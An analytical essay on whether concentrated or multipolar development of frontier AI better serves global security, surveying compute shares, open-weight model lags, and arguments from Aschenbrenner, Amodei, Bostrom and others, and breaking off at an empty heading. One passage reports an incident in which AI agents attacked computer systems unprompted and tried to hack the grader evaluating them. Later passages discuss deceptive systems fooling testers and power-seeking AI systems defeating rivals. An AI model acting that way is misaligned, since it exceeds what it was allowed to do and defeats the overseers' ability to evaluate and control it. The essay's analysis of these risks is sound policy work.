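# Multipolar or concentrated development of advanced AI: which better supports global security

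## What multipolar and concentrated AI development mean, and where things stand

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time. In concentrated development, one or a few developers in one or two states build these models and decide who may use them. In multipolar development, several states or independent developers build and control AI at or near the frontier. Governments, strategists and AI researchers disagree about which leaves the world safer. Some want to keep development in a few hands so that fewer actors can race or misuse the technology. Others want many states to have frontier AI so that none can dominate the rest. A third group wants governments to share one project or halt development together.

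This is a security question because states now use AI to protect themselves and to fight. "AI security systems" do several kinds of work. In cyber defence, AI searches software for flaws, helps engineers repair them and watches networks for intruders. In intelligence analysis, it translates intercepted messages and spots changes in satellite images. In targeting, it identifies and ranks things to strike, or steers a drone towards them. In command support, it tracks forces and supplies and drafts options for a commander. Much of this work uses the same general models that companies sell to programmers and offices. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, said in June 2026 that the most capable models were appearing in drones, counter-drone defences and cyber security, and called these the "fundamental fault line" between winners and losers in war (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s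 Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Narayan was arguing for more British AI and had reason to put the point strongly, but if the minister is even partly right, who controls the most capable models matters to every defence ministry.

### Owners, developers and governments

Concentration has three levels: who owns the compute (the hardware and processing power for training and running AI models), who trains frontier models, and which states can command those developers or cut off their customers. AI development can be concentrated at one level and more widely spread at another.

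Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the strongest developers, are not among those five. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. In 2026 Epoch AI also found that a lot of the world's AI compute was not being used by the top labs, although Anthropic and OpenAI were adding compute faster than the world as a whole. Chip manufacturing is even more concentrated, with the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricating almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

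Whether AI development is concentrated depends on whether one counts companies or governments. A government can hold power over data centres it does not own and models it did not train, because the companies responsible for them are subject to its laws. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its Mythos and Fable models and barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public, and later lifted both restrictions. Several developers were competing at the time, but only one government could withhold their models.

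### Five structures, from one project to a free download

Possible arrangements for developing advanced AI form a spectrum, with a single project that has no close competitor at the concentrated end. *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, presents a set of scenarios that were discussed with technologists, policymakers and scholars. In one, the US government is alarmed by the risks and seizes control of AI development. With a few partners such as the United Kingdom, it then holds a monopoly over computing resources, data centres, advanced algorithms and talent, much as it once ran the Manhattan Project. Another scenario also moves towards a single project, but an international consortium of governments, companies and universities controls it. Many states fund the consortium, which pools computing resources and tests systems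 jointly.

The next arrangement on the spectrum is several firms in one state. Pavel and colleagues describe American companies that compete with each other, pay for almost all the research and sell their inventions to a government that understands the technology less well than they do. Although there are several developers, a single legislature or president can impose rules on all of them.

The United States and China are the obvious example of two rival powers, each with its own laboratories and its own plans for chips. One of the RAND scenarios is a "Chinese surprise", in which Huawei, Baidu and a Beijing research academy announce a breakthrough and American leaders fear that they have lost their military edge. The experts whom Pavel and colleagues consulted in 2023 thought it highly unlikely that China would produce a major new advance. Others fear a world divided between the two powers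 more than they fear either one. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of AI, told Fortune that the world should not end up with "two hegemons who each control part of the world".

A world of several independent powers would include states beyond the United States and China. The usual candidates are the middle powers, other states with real economic or technical weight. Many of them now want sovereign AI, meaning AI whose models, computing hardware and data a state controls, so that no foreign government can withdraw it. A world of several AI powers is still mostly an ambition. The closest thing to an example is the French company Mistral, whose models trail the American ones. Nolan reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, has proposed that the EU pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom.

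Open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download and run, are at the far end of the range. The Chinese company Moonshot, for example, released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026 and cannot recall the copies. The largest open models need powerful hardware, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier's performance within a year or less. At this point multipolar development starts to overlap with proliferation, the spread of dangerous AI capabilities to more states, groups or individuals. The two should be kept distinct, because when Moonshot publishes its weights, many more people can use a strong model, but the number of organisations able to build the next one hardly changes.

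Several of these structures can exist at once. Which matters most depends on what Winter-Levy calls the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives. If the gap is small, a state that loses access to an American model can download something nearly as good. But the few leading developers, and the government with authority over them, control systems that nobody else can replace if the gap is large and growing.

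Writers on advanced AI also use "multipolar" for a world of many autonomous AI systems, each with its own goals. Pavel and colleagues meant this possibility when they wrote that AI could become "an actor, not just a factor". Its opposite is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". A world can be multipolar in one sense and not in the other. For example, one company could run a million AI agents with conflicting aims, or ten states could each run one obedient system. The dispute over multipolar development is about states and firms, and it presupposes that they keep control of what they build.

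### The vocabulary of stability

Strategic stability is a condition in which rivals have little reason to strike first in a crisis (crisis stability) or to race to build up arms. Nuclear powers have relied on crisis stability for decades, since a state that can retaliate after an attack does not need to strike first. AI could weaken this stability by threatening the ability to retaliate. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert opinion, lists cyberwarfare "potentially capable of completely disabling retaliatory capabilities" among the weapons that some experts expect from advanced AI. A government that believed its rival was months away from such a weapon would have a reason to strike while its own missiles still worked.

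Arms-race stability applies outside crises, and it holds when neither side sees much to gain from building up its forces. The American takeover in the RAND scenarios would threaten it even if no one used or threatened force, since other governments might start their own AI programmes for fear of falling behind. One part of stability can exist without the other. During much of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each had forces that could survive a first strike, yet both kept building more.

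Many arms races arise from the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Missile defence is the textbook example. Suppose a state uses AI to track and intercept incoming missiles far better than before. Its leaders may want only to survive an attack, but its rival now has a weaker deterrent and cannot be sure of those leaders' motives. The rival therefore builds more missiles, which starts a race that neither state wanted.

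The severity of the dilemma depends partly on the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack with a technology compared with defending against it. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had used security fixes for the Firefox browser to build working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, which exposed the vulnerabilities, but they had not yet reached users. Attackers have the advantage until users receive the update, after which those particular attacks lose their value. The balance therefore depends on how fast defenders can distribute a fix as well as on how good the model is.

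A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. Amadori and colleagues use the name "dominance doctrine" for the argument that AI could produce such an advantage. In their account, AI systems first come to do most AI research. Progress then compounds, and a small lead widens because better systems do better research. The leader applies its AI to weapons and production until it can neutralise every opponent's defences with few resources and little risk. It might then, for example, order all other states to close their AI programmes and enforce the order.

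Each of these steps is a conjecture, and two other camps in the same survey reject the conclusion. Adherents of the "extinction doctrine" accept the predicted speed but deny that anyone, including the leader, would stay in control of such a system. Adherents of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over a great deal of human work without giving any state a weapon that beats all others. Much of the disagreement over concentration stems from this dispute, because people who expect a six-month lead to widen without limit judge its importance very differently from those who expect rivals to close it within months.

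### Who has what in late 2026

Computing hardware is the most unevenly distributed part of AI development. Nolan reported in June 2026 that the United States and China together control roughly 90 percent of global AI computing infrastructure, crediting Epoch AI. That number probably comes from Epoch AI's estimate for May 2025, which put about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters in the United States and 15 percent in China. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gave a lower combined share of about 82 percent, with 72 percent attributed to the United States and about 10 percent to China. It counted compute since 2022 and included chips that China makes itself. The older figure counts known clusters and the newer one relies on customs records, so the difference between them does not prove that other countries have gained ground. By either estimate, the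 United States has between five and seven times as much computing power for AI as China.

Smuggling makes China's share of the world's AI compute uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s, the Nvidia chip used as a common unit, into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. That implies a total of around two million, or some 12 percent of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI counts worldwide, which is reasonably close to the newer estimate. Domestic production will not close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's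 Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Everyone else shares the remaining 10 to 18 percent, which may be the hardest limit on a middle power that wants to train its own frontier model.

American companies also lead in models, though their order changes with the test. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, placed Google's new model third on 18 November, behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. On Arena, where users compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one, Google held the first three places in the week of 16 to 22 November, Meta was fourth, and Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh. The highest-ranked Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was 22nd, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on the ranking from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The gap is smaller than that rank suggests.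 Kimi K3 had 1,488 points and the leader 1,527, and under the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point gap means that voters would prefer the leader about 56 times in 100. Arena's votes measure what users like, as IT之家 cautions, so they are a poor guide to what a model could do in a cyberattack.

China's strength in AI lies in its number of capable developers. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier champions with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese developers. Epoch AI calculates that China's six leading AI firms so far earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Development within China is therefore spread across many firms, but they are all under a single government.

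Many of those Chinese firms publish their weights, and the best open-weight models are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the day a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on a common scale. On 3 December 2026, the strongest open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the strongest American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap had been 64 days when its weights came out a month earlier, and the gap grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, as Raschka notes, so the lag behind the best existing systems is probably longer.

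Other measurements give a similar range. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, with a gap in capability about as large as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The measured gap depends a good deal on the choice of test. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index so that 60 percent of it rested on private questions or withheld answers, and the gap between the best proprietary model and the best open model grew from 3 points to 12. Developers of open models may have fitted them too closely to the public tests, or the new tasks may be harder and spread all models further apart. The change in the index is not enough to tell which.

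Open models lag behind the best proprietary models by somewhat more in cyber operations, where a downloaded model can do harm soonest, than in general ability. Epoch AI estimated the cyber lag at six to seven months in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. The British government's AI safety institute had estimated four to seven months in August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Defenders with access to the best proprietary models therefore have roughly half a year to find and repair flaws before anyone with enough hardware can search for them using a comparable open model, whose safeguards users can remove.

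## The case for keeping development in a few hands

Defenders have a half-year head start in finding software flaws. Advocates of concentrated development want longer head starts that cover everything dangerous frontier AI may be able to do, including designing new weapons.

Advocates of concentrated development argue that each additional developer adds risk, because any developer might carelessly lose control of a powerful system or build one to attack somebody. Each has its own managers, deadlines and aims, and global security depends on all of them behaving well. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives the example of North Korea in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. The US government believes that North Korea has a national biological weapons programme but only a limited ability to genetically engineer organisms. Aschenbrenner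 suspects that the programme's main constraint is its small circle of top scientists, and that millions of AI scientists would remove that constraint. Precautions at laboratories in California would not make North Korea use its own system safely.

A large lead also gives a developer time to work on safety. Aschenbrenner expects an "intelligence explosion", a period of very fast progress once AI systems do AI research. During it, developers might need to pause for six months, or move much of their compute to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. A developer with a two-year lead could pause for six months and still be first, but one with a two-month lead would end up four months behind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce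 the risk. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to show the failures researchers needed to study, but current models do show them.

A few sites are easier to guard and inspect than many. Aschenbrenner's *IV. The Project* (2024) says that protection against Chinese espionage would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work inside secure government facilities and physical protection for data centres. He doubts that a private company could manage this alone. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to set up and secure a national programme, claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory. Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and a regulator that wanted to inspect every developer this way could do so far more easily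 with three than with thirty. But the gain in security may be smaller than it looks, because a merged project as large as the companies it replaced would have about as many employees to bribe, and foreign spies would have only one target to study.

Finally, the few who hold the most dangerous tools could keep them from everyone else. The precedent is nuclear energy, where the United States offered help with peaceful uses in return for a non-proliferation regime that American military power ultimately upheld. Aschenbrenner considers this the only approach that anyone has shown to work. The regime did not stop Israel, India, Pakistan or North Korea from building nuclear weapons, although fewer countries have them today than many governments feared in the 1960s. Inspectors can also track uranium much more easily than copies of an AI model.

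### One project, one bloc or two superpowers

People who accept these premises still disagree about how few developers there should be. Nick Bostrom's singleton is the extreme case. Amadori and colleagues quote a definition in which a singleton makes the final decisions and can prevent "any threats to its own existence and supremacy". In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that if AI improved fast enough, the leading project could gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it to form a singleton. This was more a forecast than a recommendation. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI system. It would end wars and arms races between great powers because it would have no rival, but a bad singleton might last indefinitely. Bostrom wanted AI projects to collaborate and share the benefits with all of humanity.

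Aschenbrenner expects the leading American laboratories to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a single national project, perhaps through a joint venture with cloud companies and the government. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and democratic allies would form a coalition. He presents this mainly as a prediction, but he also calls it "the only sane one" of the available options, so it is fair to count him as an advocate. He expected the project to be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028. In December 2026 the American laboratories were still competitors, although the government's order in June to cut off foreign users had shown how much control it has without a merger.

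Aschenbrenner accepts so much concentration because he thinks a fairly small lead could decide a war. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which he credits the American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. If superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human, could compress decades of military research into a few years, a lead of one to three years might have a similar effect. He also thinks it plausible that "mere months could be decisive", but only if the intelligence explosion is so fast that a few months separate roughly human-level AI from AI far beyond it.

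The Gulf War is good evidence that a technological lead of decades can defeat a large army, but not that AI will compress those decades into months. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report the sceptics' point that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before anyone can use them. A leader might have designs for a superior air force and still need years to build it. Aschenbrenner answers that robot factories would speed up production too, which adds another conjecture to the argument. A lead of months matters most in hacking, because software doesn't have to be manufactured.

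The first recommendation in the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that equals or exceeds human abilities in every cognitive domain. The proposal is looser than the single project that name suggests. It relies on multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and on a "DX" rating, which would move the project's orders to the front of the queue for supplies. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, said in an interview for Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch.

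The Commission therefore wants several firms in one state, and wants that state to be first. Neither of its two specific measures is about using a lead for safety. It also dislikes multipolarity in general, because it sees China's pursuit of "multipolarization" as an attempt to weaken the United States and its democratic allies.

Amodei wants several firms in a bloc of democracies to develop advanced AI. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed that democracies secure their supply of chips, develop AI quickly and deny advanced chips to their adversaries. They would use AI to gain military superiority and offer its benefits to countries that supported them. Amadori and colleagues quote his hope that this could produce a "durable advantage" and even an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

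By 2026 Amodei had changed his mind about how fast AI should advance but not about who should lead. In September he called for companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, proposed legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over the development of its own successors. He still opposes a pause, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He would keep export controls on chips while seeking an understanding with China on safety. In May Anthropic had argued that democracies already held a substantial lead in compute and mainly needed to avoid squandering it.

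Unlike Aschenbrenner, Amodei gives competition between firms a role. He argues that a company with good safety practices can attract researchers and customers, and that its competitors then copy those practices. A single national project would have no competitors to copy it. Amodei's company would be one of the few left at the frontier under his plan, which is a reason to check his argument carefully but not to dismiss it.

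Another version would leave advanced AI to two superpowers, which would hold back everyone else. It is usually paired with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposed form of deterrence in which each superpower would sabotage the other's bid for dominance. Amodei's call for coordination with China is a small step towards this arrangement. He welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline is still far from an agreement to police other countries. Under Aschenbrenner's proposal, the United States would offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly going to win. China would accept American leadership in return for a promise of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits.

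### The argument from repeated draws

The claim that more developers mean more danger can be expressed mathematically. Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn that might contain a black one, a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it. If each AI project is a draw with an independent probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, all *n* projects avoid catastrophe with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability of at least one catastrophe is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which rises with *n*.

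If each project's risk *p* is 2 percent, a figure used only for illustration, five projects have a total risk of about 10 percent and twenty have a total risk of about 33 percent. To keep the total for ten projects below 5 percent, each would have to hold its own risk to about 0.5 percent. Even a government that trusts its own laboratories can therefore worry about the risk added by ten more projects.

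The projects' risks are probably not independent, however. Developers hire from the same pool of researchers, read the same papers and train similar models in similar ways. If the usual training method has a hidden flaw, all the projects have it, and one more project that uses the method adds little risk. The table shows the total risk when some or all of each project's 2 percent comes from a shared flaw.

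| Number of projects | No shared risk | Half shared | All shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 10% | 6% | 2% |
| 20 | 33% | 19% | 2% |

Events in 2026 suggest that much of the risk is shared among developers. In an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the grader evaluating them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei writes that similar but milder incidents happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier developer should act as if this one had been its own. The resemblance points to a common cause, perhaps in how companies train their agents, although independent accidents could produce the same pattern if accidents were common. The difference in severity suggests that some of the risk still depends on the developer.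 Extra developers would then add danger, though less than the simple formula implies.

The number of projects may also not be the right measure of risk. A merged project that trained as many risky models as five separate companies might have as many chances to cause a disaster as they did. Merging them reduces the risk only if the new project trains fewer such models or makes each one safer.

Each developer's risk, *p*, is not fixed either. Amodei objects to describing AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice", because the risk depends on how carefully developers train and test their systems and whether they hold back a model that looks wrong. The number of developers may also affect how careful they are. Going from three developers to six keeps the total risk about the same only if each one's risk halves, and more than doubles it if competition makes them all hurry. Researchers use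 formal models of AI races to try to work out which is more likely.

Another reply is that several developers might be able to contain each other's failures, whereas a monopolist's faulty system would face no rival of similar strength. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. Suppose again that each project has a 2 percent risk of failure, and that nobody can contain a monopolist's failure. Five projects are then safer than one if the other four can contain more than about four in five failures. With twenty projects, the others must contain more than about 19 in 20. Defenders might manage that against some cyberattacks, because they can repair software and restore systems, but a new pathogen that was already spreading would be much harder to contain.

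These two replies from defenders of multipolar development weaken each other. If all the projects share a flaw, adding projects does little harm, but the other projects are poorly placed to correct one project's failure. If the risks are independent, the other projects can help, but there are more failures to correct.

The arithmetic also doesn't particularly support having exactly one project. If each project carries an independent risk of 2 percent, cutting the number of projects from twenty to three lowers the total risk from 33 percent to 6 percent and leaves two rivals that could respond to a mistake. Cutting from three to one lowers the risk by only four more percentage points and removes those rivals. On this argument alone, a few competent developers under common rules look better than a monopoly, a conclusion closer to Amodei's position than to Aschenbrenner's.

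### Keeping the lead and using it well

Every version of the case depends on the leader staying ahead. Early in 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, that three to five American companies could build models at or near the frontier and that one Chinese company had joined them. The three-month lag that Raschka measured for the best Chinese open-weight model probably understates the American lead. Even so, the lead looks closer to Aschenbrenner's two months than to his two years, and a six-month pause might erase it.

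Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the American lead in AI should be measured in compute rather than months of research. Parrack puts the compute advantage at about nine to one, somewhat higher than Epoch AI's figures imply. As AI systems take over more of the research, compute increasingly replaces staff, because more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments at the same time. The United States could then slow down without losing much of its lead. Parrack also considers the danger that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. If five American companies shared a nine-to-one advantage equally, each would have less than twice China's pooled total. That is a better argument for a single American project than the claim that each additional developer adds another chance of disaster, although an agreement to pool compute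 in an emergency might work just as well.

Another danger is that export controls fail during a slowdown. In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought China had a reasonable chance of making adequate AI chips at scale within a few years. Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's output suggest that China has not done so yet. Aschenbrenner also feared that China would steal the algorithms or the trained models, which could erase much of the lead regardless of chips. Rendall and colleagues add that the United States is not guaranteed to win, so a race to concentrate AI in one country could end with it concentrated in China.

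Whoever holds the lead also has to use it well. Companies are tempted to use it to gain market share, and the purpose of the Commission's programme is speed. Aschenbrenner thinks that a government with a clear chain of command would handle the hard decisions more seriously than competing start-ups, although he is not confident that it would be competent. Centralisation does not bring safety by itself, and *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) sets out seven safety features to reduce the risks if the US government took direct control of AGI development.

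The holder might also abuse its power, which is the main fear of those who want many developers. Aschenbrenner takes this concern seriously. He writes that he does not know what the right values are, so he trusts in error correction, experimentation and competition. Once the laboratories had merged, he would rely on American courts, laws and military norms to provide these. Those institutions have long restrained American governments, but they have never had to restrain one whose army and police did not need human cooperation.

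Finally, rivals have to tolerate the lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. Aschenbrenner predicts that countries would have a strong incentive to disable an enemy's data centres before the enemy pulled irreversibly ahead. He would reduce this incentive by offering China a deal once an American victory was certain. But by then China would have the most to fear and the least time to act, and it would have to trust a promise of non-interference that it could not enforce.

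## The case for many independent developers

Supporters of multipolar development want a balance of power, in which every developer faces rivals strong enough to resist it and expose its mistakes. They prefer this to an arrangement in which a country must depend on a promise it cannot enforce.

In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published in August 2026, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg calls balance of power "the foundation of safety". He rejects the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power can make it safe. He writes that people who hoped an absolute power would look after them have historically been disappointed. Yoshua Bengio applies the same distrust to states when he warns about a world divided between two hegemons. One can favour many developers without believing that AI is safe. Zuckerberg complains that AI developers talk too much about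 doom, but Bengio has warned for years that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

### Rivals as a safeguard

Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds work on new technologies, sets out the reasons at greater length in *Multipolar AI is Underrated* (2025). Duettmann claims only that people have neglected multipolar futures and that these might be the lesser evil.

Much of the argument for many independent developers is that they would limit the damage when something goes wrong. If all the most capable AI is in one place, an accident there affects everything, and spies and extortionists have an obvious target. The organisation may also decay from within, even if its founders are good. Duettmann expects people to compete fiercely for control of an institution with ultimate power, and expects the ruthless to do well. If several organisations had comparable AI, a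 criminal or a tyrant who captured one of them would still have to deal with the others. Rivals might also feel less pressure to attack first, since none would expect to lose everything to a single winner. Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international relations, made a related argument for the slow spread of nuclear weapons.

Outsiders also find errors that a developer misses. Duettmann points out that large numbers of users, trying things the developer never thought of, have found faults in released models that extensive internal testing had not. A single organisation would probably test less than a whole industry does, so a deceptive AI system would have a better chance of fooling it. The users' discoveries are good evidence for having many testers but weaker evidence for having many developers, because a monopolist could invite thousands of outsiders to test its models. But competition gives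 developers a motive to publicise the faults they find in each other's models. Finding a fault in an open-weight model doesn't help much if the developer can't recall the copies.

A lone developer could permanently impose its own values, or its government's, on everyone. *The value of moral diversity*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, links concentrated power to fewer value systems among the people who shape the future. Diversity has drawbacks, but it allows moral trade, in which groups with different values each give way on what matters less to them. A group that cares mostly about wilderness and a group that cares mostly about religious freedom can make such a bargain, but only if both have some power. Duettmann notes that some people favour American dominance because it might lock in Enlightenment values worldwide. They accept that the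 choice of values would be permanent and trust their own side to choose well.

Duettmann also claims that unipolar government has tended to coincide with totalitarianism and even genocide, while more divided institutions have proved resilient. This evidence comes from within individual countries, because nobody has ever governed the whole world. It supports dividing power within a state at least as much as dividing AI among states.

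### When the rivals are AI systems

The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein make a more formal argument in their draft paper *The Polarity Problem*. The argument is about AI systems that seek power for themselves rather than about states or firms, so only part of it applies to governments.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new system has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 percent chance of a good outcome, but if a large population of systems survives, about 10 percent of them will be on humanity's side. People might then survive as members of a coalition, as small states do in world politics. A commenter on Duettmann's post adds that humans too weak to defeat either of two superintelligent systems might still decide which of them wins.

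If each of ten independent systems has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. A flaw common to all ten would leave it at 10 percent. One friendly system would also be a weak ally if the other nine cooperated. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that a long war among the systems could kill human bystanders, and that a sufficiently high risk of such a war could make relying on a single system safer. On balance, they still prefer the multipolar world.

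They go on to ask whether such a world would last. Their model has three quantities: the second system's lag behind the first (*L*), the time the first needs to prepare and carry out an attack (*A*), and the time the second needs to prepare a defence (*D*). The first system wins outright if it can strike before the second is ready, that is, if

*A* < *L* + *D*.

The defender has to make up its lag before it can start preparing, so it can lose even if defence is quicker than attack. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, the average lag is 60 units of time, an attack takes 6 and a defence takes 3, and a single winner is almost certain. With a lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and a defence time of 3, the probability of a single winner falls to about 0.3 percent. They think it fairly likely that defence will take longer than attack, and also fairly likely that the lag will be longer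 than the attack. Either is enough for a single winner. By their reckoning, the outcome they prefer, in which there is no single winner, may not come about unless people work for it.

More developers would help by shortening the lag between the first and the second. Suppose an attack takes 60 days and a defence 30, so the runner-up survives only if it is less than 30 days behind. If *n* developers reach the critical level at random times spread evenly over two years, the average lag between the first and second is two years divided by *n* + 1. That is six months with three developers and two months with eleven. It takes about two dozen to bring the average below 30 days. If the defence took 10 days instead of 30, the runner-up could survive a lag of up to 50 days, and about fourteen developers would bring the average below that. Real developers copy each other, so they tend to arrive closer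 together than this, although one that had automated its research might get much further ahead of the rest.

In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, called for "d/acc", in which "acc" stands for acceleration and the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic. Society would speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, rather than speeding up or slowing down all technology. Examples are air filtering that limits epidemics, secure software, and tools that help people judge what is true. If defence is cheap and widely available, many developers can coexist without a central authority to watch them all.

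Buterin doubted that a balance among many AI developers would last by itself, because he had spent years trying to stop any one program or group from dominating Ethereum. In a series of Twitter polls, he also asked his followers whether they would rather let a named group monopolise advanced AI or delay the technology for ten years. A majority chose the delay in all nine cases. His followers don't represent the general public, but the result suggests that many people who like technology dislike an AI monopoly more than a delay.

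Duettmann wants funders to support similar tools. One example is seL4, the small core of an operating system. Each program running on it can access only the memory it has explicit permission to use, so an intruder who breaks into one program gains little else. Mathematicians have proved that this separation holds, and vehicles that used seL4 withstood attacks in a test by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Duettmann would like institutions to work the same way. Another candidate is homomorphic encryption, which lets computers process data without decrypting it, so organisations could train AI together without handing their data to a central owner. Duettmann acknowledges that it is not yet practical for large AI systems.

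### Who gains from wider development

Zuckerberg deliberately published his essay on the same day that Meta released a new model. According to *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026), Meta has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, none of which has relied on open models in the same way. A company that is behind loses less by giving a model away, and a free model makes it harder for the leaders to charge for theirs. iNews24 (2026), a Korean news site, interprets Meta's move as an attempt to win customers from OpenAI and Anthropic and as a response to Chinese open models. Meta had turned to closed models after its earlier Llama series disappointed, so its commitment to openness has varied with its position in the market.

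Zuckerberg also defended distillation, the training of a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chan reports that he wants to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Distillation helps developers who are behind, including Chinese companies, which the Trump administration has promised to stop from distilling American models. If effective, it narrows the gap between the leading developer and the rest, as a balance of power requires, but it also gives the leader less reason to invest in staying ahead.

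Griffin and Wagner (2026), in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*, place Zuckerberg's essay among the statements AI executives write to establish their company's place in the field. Amodei's essays belong to the same genre, so the writers' commercial interests are no reason to prefer one side. Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026) endorses decentralised AI but calls Zuckerberg the last person anyone should trust to deliver it.

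Meta's plan would also probably not create many developers. Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a personal computer, under an open licence, and promised to release the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. Under the plan that iNews24 describes, Meta's independent board decides on safety standards and whether to release a model. Millions of people might use and modify Meta's models, which would weaken any firm that sold access to similar ones. But Meta would still train the models it released, and could stop releasing them at any time.

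Other supporters also stand to gain. Middle powers that pay for sovereign AI want protection from foreign orders, and their own technology companies want the contracts. China gains if American dominance weakens. Duettmann's institute gives $3 million to $5 million a year in grants in the areas the post recommends. These interests are a reason to ask for evidence. The most careful attempt to weigh that evidence comes from researchers who began with a narrower question.

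### One Western project or several

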